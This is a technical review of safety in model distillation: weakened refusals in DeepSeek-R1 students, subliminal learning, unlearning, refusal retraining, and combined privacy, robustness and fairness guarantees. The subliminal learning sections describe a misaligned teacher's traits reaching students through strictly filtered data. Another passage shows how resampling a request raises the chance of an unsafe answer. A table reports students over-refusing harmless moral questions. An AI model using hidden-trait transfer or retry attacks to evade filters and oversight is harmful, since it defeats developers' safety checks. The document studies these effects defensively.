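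If the student could already refuse, training may overwrite that ability, because the new examples change the weights it depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

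### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek-R1 is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, meaning one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 and its students, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models. R1's training included a reinforcement learning stage with a separate safety reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 samples written by R1. It used no reinforcement learning on the students and documents no safety training for them.

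The students refuse some harmful requests, and may have learned to do so from R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of a student's reasoning often determined whether it would refuse, and that the same opening sentences had broadly similar effects in a Llama student and a Qwen student. But these refusals are fragile. For one harmful request, the Llama student's average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 with one opening sentence and 0.00 with another that meant almost the same thing.

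In a comparison of 32 open models, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found that the R1 students were consistently less safe than their base models. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, looked beyond refusals and compared four R1 students with instruction-tuned models, which are ordinary chat models without the extra reasoning training. The results were mixed:

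| Dimension | Measure | Instruction-tuned models | R1 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Harmful requests handled safely | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity | Average toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyping | Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Ethics | Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Ethics | Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
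| Limits of knowledge | Declined questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Privacy | Personal details leaked, no attack | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Privacy | Personal details leaked, under attack | 96.5% | 49.7% |

In the privacy test, the prompt contained people's details, followed by a request for them. In the "no attack" row, the prompt also contained examples of refusing to disclose such details.

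Some of these averages are misleading. Almost all the stereotyping came from the smallest student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that gave stereotyped answers 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. The other three students gave such answers between 0% and 2% of the time. The baseline averages for toxicity and moral judgements also include a fifth model that has no R1 counterpart. Without that model, toxicity rises only from 20.0 to 20.3 and accuracy on moral questions falls only from 53.4% to 52.5%. The small rise in toxicity is itself an average of large changes in opposite directions, since the score halved for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and more than doubled for the Llama student.

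The 7-billion-parameter student was trained from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but compared with a general chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results therefore show what a developer gives up by choosing an R1 student over a chat model of the same size, but not that distillation removed safety training, since the mathematics model may never have had any.

### Distilling the refusals themselves

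An obvious remedy is to put harmful requests in the transfer set. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three students on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all from a set designed to test safety. They measured how often each student gave an unsafe answer to 3,150 new prompts. The rate for o1-mini was 3.1%.

| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all of the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
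| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama could be due to chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave almost the same result, 19.8%.

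An automated judge classed a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small student may copy the discussion and miss the judgement behind it. When Zhang and colleagues removed these answers, two students became safer than before training, and Gemma lost less safety. This is good evidence that the boundary answers made the students less safe, although the smaller dataset may account for part of the difference. The students still got worse at mathematics. Their scores on school word problems fell by 5 to 8 percentage points after training on all the answers, and by 4 to 9 after training on simple refusals.

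Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had several reasoning models write out why they were refusing a request, then trained six students on this reasoning. Larger teachers were safer themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its token probabilities tended to be closer to those of the model it had started from than when it gave a safe one, which suggests that the original model's behaviour had persisted through the training.

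The students also answered the same request inconsistently. For many requests that got an unsafe answer on the first try, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. A refusal rate based on one answer per request can therefore understate the risk from a user who tries again. If a student has a 10% chance of answering a request unsafely, someone who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

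Pathmanathan and Huang used this inconsistency by generating eight answers and keeping the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it lowered scores on two general benchmarks by 8% and 11% and requires generating eight times as much text.

### Subliminal learning

So far, the student has failed to learn something that the developer wanted it to learn. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first reported the effect, and they later published it in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). Their main experiment had five steps:

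1. Instruct a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers that preferred other animals, did not have this effect. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in the prompt instead of training the student on them, its preferences did not change, so the effect did not come from the model reading a coded message.

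More worrying traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. They had this teacher generate numbers and removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. In another experiment, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for controls.

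Most developers filter synthetic data to try to keep out a teacher's faults. These results show that a dataset can pass a strict filter and still carry the fault.

### The theorem about one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this must happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L, such as one that rewards naming owls, and the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher on any inputs. The student's step also lowers L, except in a special case where it has no effect.

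For a student that minimises the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, the argument is short. Let a be the teacher's change in weights, which points in the direction that lowers L fastest. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs on the transfer set for each small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs there change by about J·a, and the student's gradient step towards them is

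b = η · Jᵀ · J · a

where η is the student's learning rate. The inner product of the two steps is then

a · b = η · ‖J · a‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction. It fails to make progress on L only if J·a is zero, meaning the teacher's step did not change the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about.

A model with two weights illustrates this. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1). Training the teacher to give a higher output at (0, 1) moves its weights to (1, 1.2). The developer then trains the student to match the teacher only at (2, 1), where the teacher outputs 3.2 and the student outputs 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the student's weights to (1.04, 1.02). Its output at (0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.02, towards the teacher's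 1.2, although the student never trained on that input.

If the student instead starts from (1.5, 0.8), its output at (2, 1) is 3.8. Imitating the teacher lowers that output and moves the student's weights to (1.38, 0.74). At (0, 1), the student's output falls from 0.8 to 0.74, further from the teacher's. The difference between the models at (2, 1) now comes mostly from where they started, so it no longer reflects what the teacher learned.

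The theorem doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass to the student, because it covers a single small step and guarantees no minimum amount of progress. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher got its preference from an instruction and the student took many steps on sampled text. Cloud and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the theorem's conditions, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs unrelated to digits and trained the student to match only those outputs on random images. The student still learned to recognise digits, but only if its initial weights matched the teacher's or produced similar behaviour.

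### When teacher and student start from different weights

Language models show the same dependence. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for an animal generally did not pass between different GPT models, or between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. The exception was the pair GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the test with two open models. Qwen students were trained on numbers from OLMo teachers with a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. After training, the students named the teacher's animal less often. The rate fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for cats, from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and from 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers. With Qwen teachers and OLMo students, no rate rose by more than 1.3 percentage points.

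However, using a teacher from another model family offers only partial protection. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that, under some conditions, positive sentiment towards subjects such as New York City can pass between families through normal-looking text. Ordinary text gives a teacher many more ways to express an attitude than numbers do, so a filter is more likely to miss some of them.

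Models from different points in the same pretraining run can also pass traits to each other. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested every pairing of 13 such checkpoints. The effect was weak in early checkpoints and rose sharply in later ones, and it generally grew as either the teacher or the student received more pretraining.

A student model can acquire a trait from another model without training on any text that model wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own answers and a judge model with a trait scored them. In some of the 48 settings tested, the student acquired the judge's trait from the scores alone. A developer who uses a model only to grade training data should keep a record of that model too.

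### How durable the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA's rank determines how many parameters it adds to the model. Qwen students mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training with a teacher that favoured wolves, they did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

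The effect also depended on the system prompt, the hidden instruction at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, and when tested without it, mentioned wolves only 13% of the time.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to plant a trait, but it shouldn't reassure developers much. Many of them use LoRA because it is cheap, and they usually keep the same system prompt in training and deployment. The strongest results also come from OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

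A trait can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to prefer owls and had it generate numbers. They trained a fresh copy on those numbers, had that copy generate numbers for the next, and continued for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, first-generation students in 55.6% of answers, and tenth-generation students in 21.1%. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation. These figures come from three chains, two of which were chosen because most of their teachers' answers passed the filter, so a typical chain may behave differently.

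When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but on every test prompt their activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the owl-loving teachers. Adding one student's shift to the activations of an untrained Qwen2.5 made it talk about owls, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that remains in the model and could appear under another prompt. Developers should test a student with the system prompts it will be used with, including those that customers may write.

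### Unlearning by distillation

Starting the student from different weights can help when the developer doesn't want it to inherit everything from the teacher. Unlearning is training that makes a model behave as though it had never learned certain material, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues showed that a few steps of further fine-tuning can undo it, even when the model had unlearned the material by imitating a model that had never seen it. The unlearning had changed the model's answers but left the ability in its weights.

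They then distilled the unlearned model into a student with random initial weights. The student learned the teacher's behaviour without the hidden ability, so further fine-tuning was much less effective at restoring that ability. The student was safer than its teacher because it could learn only what the teacher's outputs showed.

Training a language model from random weights takes a lot of computing power. Lee, Foote and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then distils the unlearned model into the noisy copy. More noise removes more of the hidden ability but requires more training to restore the model's other abilities. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% as much computing power as retraining and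 needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The method suits abilities that the developer wants to remove, but it doesn't help with refusals, which the student still has to learn from examples.

### Training the student to be safe again

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, restore refusals using the student's own answers. The method assumes that a student that complies with harmful requests may still be able to recognise them:

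1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful request telling the student that the request is harmful and it should refuse.
2. Collect the student's reasoning and refusals, along with its ordinary answers to harmless requests.
3. Discard every answer that a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, rejects.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, without the added instruction.

The case for self-generated data is that it changes the student less than a teacher's data would. Suppose a student responds to a request with a harmful answer 60% of the time, a long refusal 30% and a short refusal 10%. Removing the harmful answers leaves 75% long refusals and 25% short ones. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, which Lee and colleagues prove is the minimum for any safe distribution. A teacher that always gave the short refusal would raise the divergence to −ln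 0.1 = 2.30. The added instruction can also change the mix of refusals, so ThinkSafe doesn't quite reach the minimum.

The instruction is necessary, though. Without it, Lee and colleagues kept a request only if all five of the student's sampled answers were safe. A request that the student handles safely half the time meets that condition only 3% of the time. The training set therefore consisted mostly of requests the student already handled well, and the largest Qwen3 student did not become safer.

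The table shows each student before and after ThinkSafe. The first results column gives harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the last gives average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

| Student | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 67.3% → 53.0% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
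| R1 student, 7 billion | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| R1 student, 8 billion | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |

ThinkSafe did little or no harm to these students' reasoning ability, but the R1 students were still far from safe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on a model with no earlier safety training, which might explain why it worked less well on the R1 students.

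Using a teacher can sometimes give better safety results. STAR-1, which uses 1,000 selected examples of a larger model's safety reasoning, reduced harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter R1 student to 21.3%, but the student also refused 12% of harmless requests and its reasoning accuracy fell to 64.5%. Training on fixed refusals without reasoning left more harmful answers than either method, at 32.4%, and made the student refuse half of the harmless requests.

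ThinkSafe also takes little compute. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, generating the data took 27 minutes and training took 2.6 hours on two H100 graphics processors. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward took 21.3 hours and produced a less safe model. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher was a copy of the student given the refusal instruction, took 37.2 hours and produced a model about as safe as ThinkSafe's and slightly better at reasoning.

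Lee and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training data and to count harmful answers in the tests. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, that kind can enter the training data and also go uncounted in the tests. The tests also covered only single requests, not longer conversations. A developer who uses the method should score the student with a different classifier, have people read a sample of the answers, and test enough requests to support the safety claim. A student that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still fail on about 1% of similar requests.

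## Combining several guarantees in one pipeline

A developer who has checked a student model for privacy, robustness, fairness and refusals has four separate results, perhaps from different versions of the model. Users need one claim about the version they will run. That claim should identify the final weights and number format, the people whose data the privacy bound ε covers, the population each test sampled from, and the confidence that all parts of the claim are true at once.

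### The union bound

Suppose a developer runs three checks on a finished student, for certified accuracy, the gap between groups and the refusal rate. Each produces a limit that holds with 95% confidence, so each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum, 15%, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. For k checks with error chances e₁ to e_k, the union bound is

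Pr[all k hold] ≥ 1 − (e₁ + … + e_k)

Multiplying the three confidence levels gives 0.95³ = 85.7%, but this is valid only if the errors are independent. There is no reason to expect independence when the checks are run on the same student, often with overlapping test data. Suppose there are 100 equally likely test samples and each check gives a wrong result on five of them. If these sets of five don't overlap, at least one check is wrong on 15 of the samples. The developer can't rule this out, so 85% is the figure to report. The difference is small for three checks but grows as more are added. For 20 checks, multiplication gives 36% and the union bound gives 0%.

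To reach 95% confidence in the whole claim, the developer can run each of the three checks at 98.33% confidence. Showing that a student fails on at most 1% of harmful requests then takes 408 requests without a failure instead of 299. A proof of differential privacy doesn't count toward the 5% allowed for error, because it doesn't depend on a sample.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the union bound to three layers of safety checks around an AI agent. It also gives a tighter bound that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but this tighter bound is wrong. If the three layers only ever fail together, and do so 5% of the time, the agent is safe 95% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. Adding back only two of the three pairwise probabilities gives a valid bound.

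The other option is the chain rule, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second layer's success rate among cases that passed the first, and so on. The result is exact even if the layers aren't independent, but the developer has to measure each layer's success rate on the cases that reached it.

### Why a test set can't both choose and certify

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a student and will release one that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. A version that fails on 1% of such requests has a 4.9% chance of passing. If all 20 versions fail at this rate and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer would then claim 95% confidence that the released version's failure rate is below 1%, although a version passed mostly because 20 were tested.

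The developer can restore the 95% confidence by testing the chosen version, and no other, on 300 fresh requests. Alternatively, the developer can apply the union bound to the 20 versions and test each at 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 requests per version.

The same problem arises when a developer tests a student, repairs it and tests it again on the same requests. If test results influenced any choice, including the teacher, the temperature, the data filter's cut-off or the quantization format, the final check needs new data.

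### Compositional conformal risk control

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation of data in a method for cascades, in which a smaller model answers a query if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a larger one. The method limits how often the cascade accepts a wrong answer.

A stage's contribution to this risk is the share of all queries that it both accepts and gets wrong. If a model accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. At most one model accepts each query, so the contributions add up exactly to the total, with no need for independence. The developer can therefore split a total budget α into stage budgets α₁, α₂ and so on. In the experiments, the procedure had four steps:

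1. Use 255 queries to construct candidate budgets and confidence thresholds.
2. Use 1,000 other queries to choose the candidate with the best balance of cost and accuracy, then freeze it.
3. Run the frozen cascade on a new set of queries for each stage, and count the wrong answers m that the stage accepts among n queries.
4. Deploy the cascade only if every stage satisfies (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α_k. Otherwise, use a fallback fixed in advance.

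The added 1 treats the next user's query as an error. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that this query could equally well have appeared anywhere among the tested ones. These are the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with a total budget of 45%:

| Model | Budget | Wrong answers accepted | (m + 1)/(n + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 81 of 318 | 25.7% |
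| GLM-4, 9 billion | 13.2% | 40 of 318 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 5.5% | 7 of 384 | 2.1% |

All three stages passed. On school mathematics problems, the cascade failed because the last model's rate of 3.12% exceeded its own budget of 3.07%, even though the three corrected rates added up to only 18.2% against a total budget of 25%. The cascade would have passed with one fewer wrong answer.

The guarantee is weaker than it may look because a 45% budget is loose and fallback answers count as zero risk even when they are wrong. The 9-billion-parameter model alone was also cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, the estimated total risk was about 40% on the certification queries but 16.7% on the 300 test queries. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the two sets were probably not exchangeable. The test queries were easier in this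 case, but a developer whose users send harder queries than those in the certification set would have no guarantee.

The method covers models chained at deployment. In a training pipeline, the earlier models are no longer running when the student answers, so a wrong answer doesn't belong to any one stage and stage budgets can't limit it. The budgets can still limit errors in a dataset. If three teachers label separate parts of a transfer set, each wrong label comes from one teacher. When their wrong labels make up 2%, 2% and 1% of the set, 5% of all labels are wrong, but no formula converts that figure into an error rate for the student.

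Both the separation of data and the check in step 4 carry over to training. The check works for any single model fixed before the test. With a budget of 1% and no failures, it needs 99 requests instead of 299. However, it limits only the average risk over many repetitions of the procedure, counting a withheld student as zero risk. A student that fails on 2% of requests would still pass the 99-request check 14% of the time. A developer who wants to make a claim about one particular student should use 299 requests.

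Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a similar rule for perturbations. Suppose component i tolerates a change of m_i in its input and can magnify a change by a factor of g_i. To find what the whole chain tolerates, divide each m_i by the product of the factors of all earlier components and take the smallest result. With m₁ = 0.5, g₁ = 3 and m₂ = 0.6, the chain tolerates a change of min(0.5, 0.6/3) = 0.2. This rule too requires every component to run on the user's input, so it doesn't cover a teacher and its student.

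### Privacy against accuracy for small groups

Some guarantees make others harder to achieve. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. A gender classifier was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap. They attribute this to gradient clipping and noise. With a clipping limit of 1, a gradient of length 0.8 from a common kind of face is unchanged, while one of length 4 from a rarer kind is scaled down to a quarter of its length.

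PATE, which adds noise to teachers' votes instead of gradients, has a similar problem. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) cut the number of training images of the digit 8 in MNIST to a tenth of that for other digits. PATE classified the 8s correctly about twice as often as DP-SGD at the same ε. On house numbers, where they halved the number of 8s, both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly. PATE worked best with 10 teachers, and with 250 it hardly recognised the MNIST 8s, since each teacher had about two examples. But using many teachers makes privacy easier to protect, because noise with an average size of 20 votes, as in the earlier PATE example, would outweigh the votes of only 10 teachers.

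DP-SGD and PATE can also distort a synthetic dataset in opposite ways. Ganev found that as privacy increased, a generator trained with DP-SGD made class sizes more equal, while a PATE generator made them less equal.

More recent results show that the harm depends on the data and the metric. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues trained models on six datasets at ε = 5 for *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. It worsened equalized odds on three of the five datasets where that metric applied, and demographic parity on two. Tuning the private model's settings raised accuracy every time but eliminated the added accuracy gap on only one dataset. Tuning also adds to the privacy loss, so a developer may give up some privacy without getting a fairer model.

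Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, studied a pipeline with public pretraining, private fine-tuning, synthetic data and a student. They pretrained an image generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, fine-tuned it on real ones, and trained classifiers on the faces it generated. These are the classifiers' AUCs on real photos:

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
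| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, 40 attributes | 0.891 | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| FairFace, race, gender and age | 0.872 | 0.595 | 0.514 |

On FairFace at ε = 10, rarer groups clearly lost more accuracy. On CelebA, how common an attribute was did not predict its loss, and some common attributes, such as smiling, lost a lot. The FairFace pattern disappeared at ε = 1, but a classifier close to guessing has little accuracy left to distribute unequally, so this doesn't indicate fairness. A developer therefore can't use group size alone to predict which groups will lose accuracy and has to measure each one.

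Differential privacy (DP) may sometimes reduce bias. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared VaultGemma with models trained without DP. On one set of sentence pairs, VaultGemma assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 1B. A neutral model would score 50%. Results on generated text were mixed, and on several decision tasks the models performed too close to chance to compare. VaultGemma is also a weaker model with a different training recipe, so DP may not be the cause of the differences.

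### Privacy with certified robustness

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) combines DP-SGD with randomized smoothing in a method called DP-CERT. Smoothing works best when a network has trained on noisy copies of its training images, but extra copies could increase each record's influence. If Ana's photo had four copies and DP-SGD clipped each copy's gradient separately, her influence on a training step could be four times the limit. DP-CERT averages the gradients of her photo's copies and clips the average, so her influence stays within the limit and ε doesn't change. Smoothing the finished model is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss either.

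The image model was publicly pretrained, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with smoothing noise of σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy is measured at a Euclidean radius of 0.25.

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | None | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 3 | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT, random noise | 3 | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 3 | 87.9% | 44.3% |

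A developer can therefore have both guarantees while losing about two points of clean accuracy beyond what DP-SGD already loses. Most of the gain comes from training on noisy copies, since the ordinary model was also hard to certify. The comparison doesn't include a non-private model trained on noisy copies, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduces certified accuracy.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses training noise and smoothing noise as one procedure. This approach suits cases where an attacker can alter both the training data and the test image.

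### A ledger for six stages

Suppose a hospital wants a small assistant that looks at a photo of a patient's skin, decides whether the case is urgent, and answers questions. The hospital starts with a public model that can read and generate images and text, and fine-tunes it with DP on 40,000 records, one record per patient, at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶. This model generates synthetic photos and conversations, and the hospital trains a small student on them. The hospital then quantizes the student to 4 bits and later fine-tunes it on 5,000 new private records.

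| Stage | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Public pretraining | None for people in the public data | No certificate | No urgency decisions yet | Published rate, for this model only |
| 2. DP fine-tuning | ε = 3 for the 40,000 | Certify if patients will use this model | Measure each group | Old rate void; measure again |
| 3. Synthetic data | ε = 3 holds | Nothing to certify | Check each group's share and quality | Add harmful requests with refusals |
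| 4. Student | ε = 3 holds | Teacher's certificate void; certify student | Teacher's gap void; measure again | Teacher's rate void; measure again |
| 5. 4-bit quantization | ε = 3 holds | Void; certify again | Void; measure again | Void; measure again |
| 6. Fine-tuning on 5,000 records | ε = 3 holds for patients not in the new data; none for the 5,000 without noise | Void; certify again | Void; measure again | Void; measure again |

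Privacy is the only column where a guarantee passes from stage to stage, and it does so only if stages 3 to 5 never use the 40,000 records again. The hospital could easily break this condition by generating synthetic cases in the exact proportions of the real ones, as Archbold and colleagues did, or by choosing the student's settings based on its accuracy on patients from the 40,000. Many quantization methods also run the model on sample data to choose their number ranges, so those samples should be public or synthetic. The ε of 3 must also cover any tuning in stage 2.

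In stage 3, the hospital can generate extra cases for small groups without increasing ε, provided it doesn't take the target numbers from the private data. This corrects a group's share of the data but doesn't improve the quality of its cases, which depends on how much the generator learned about the group.

The teacher's fairness result still limits the student's gap between groups in stage 4. If the teacher's rates of catching urgent cases differ by 3 percentage points between two skin-tone groups, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 4% of urgent cases in one group and 7% in the other, the student's gap is at most 14 points. The hospital should test refusals with the system prompt that patients' conversations will use.

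Quantization may change the student very little, but stage 4 tested a different model. Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about agents. After a model update, the structure of the safety argument remains, but the developer has to re-estimate its probabilities from new runs.

In stage 6, suppose 400 of the 5,000 patients were also among the original 40,000. If the hospital fine-tunes without noise, all 5,000 lose or lack a guarantee, including those 400. If it uses DP-SGD at ε = 2, the totals are:

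| Patients | Number | Total ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in the first dataset | 39,600 | 3 |
| Only in the second | 4,600 | 2 |
| In both | 400 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Removing the 400 from the new data brings the maximum back to 3. The noise will probably reduce accuracy more than in stage 2, because the dataset is smaller. Even harmless new data can weaken refusals, so the hospital should mix in refusal examples that contain no patient data.

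The hospital would save a round of testing by swapping the last two stages. It could fine-tune the student, quantize it, and then run the three statistical checks once on the final model.

### Writing the final claim

Suppose the hospital removes the 400 returning patients, uses ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in the new fine-tuning, and tests the finished 4-bit model at 98.33% confidence per check. It uses patients and requests that played no part in any earlier choice. The model's smoothed vote gets 430 of 1,000 photos both right and certified at radius 0.25. In two groups of 600 urgent cases each, it catches 87% and 83%. It refuses all 408 harmful requests. The hospital can then claim:

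- **Privacy:** Every patient in the two training datasets has ε of at most 3 and δ of at most 10⁻⁵. People in the public pretraining data have no guarantee.
- **Robustness:** On at least 39% of similar photos, the smoothed vote is correct and no change within radius 0.25 can alter it.
- **Fairness:** The shares of urgent cases caught in the two groups differ by at most 9 points.
- **Refusals:** The model fails to refuse at most 1% of similar harmful requests.

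By the union bound, the last three statements hold together with at least 95% confidence. The robustness figure accounts for each smoothing certificate's 0.1% chance of being wrong. The hospital has to measure fairness on the smoothed vote too, because that vote can differ from the student's ordinary prediction. The privacy statement doesn't cover the test patients, whose exact results the hospital is about to publish. If they need protection, the hospital should add noise to those results and count the privacy loss.

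Even if this guarantee is valid, an attacker might still fool the model on 61% of photos.

### The Distillation Loss Statement

Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a student should report what it lost as well as what it kept. The Distillation Loss Statement has eight items, filled in here for the hospital's student:

| Item | Hospital's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment context | Sorting skin photos and answering patients' questions, with a nurse reviewing urgent cases |
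| Primary metric | Accuracy on urgent and non-urgent cases |
| Other critical capabilities | Privacy, robustness, equal detection across skin tones, refusals |
| Preservation targets | Teacher's probabilities on synthetic photos; examples of its refusals |
| Stress distributions | Noisy photos, rare conditions, darker skin, harmful requests in several languages |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Four-point detection gap; long conversations not tested |
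| Accepted losses or intended differences | Fewer refusals of harmless medical questions than the teacher |
| Deployment implication | A nurse also checks non-urgent results for the group with lower detection |

The sixth item requires the developer to disclose relevant losses that nobody measured, which a table of benchmark scores would normally omit. The seventh is included because some differences from the teacher are acceptable. A teacher may refuse too much or be overconfident, and its developer may want the student to behave differently.

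Wang sets no numerical thresholds, because an acceptable loss for a toy classifier may be unacceptable for a medical assistant. A developer using the format must therefore justify a loss, but the format can't be used to establish that the justification is good. Wang also acknowledges that many capabilities are hard to define or measure, especially when the developer can see only the teacher's answers.

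The template was designed for the step from teacher to student, so it has no separate place for the later quantization and fine-tuning. It also doesn't require a developer to distinguish a proof from a measurement, or to report ε, the unit it protects, the confidence level and the data used for selection. A developer with a pipeline like the hospital's should attach the ledger and the final claim to the statement, and update all three whenever the weights change.
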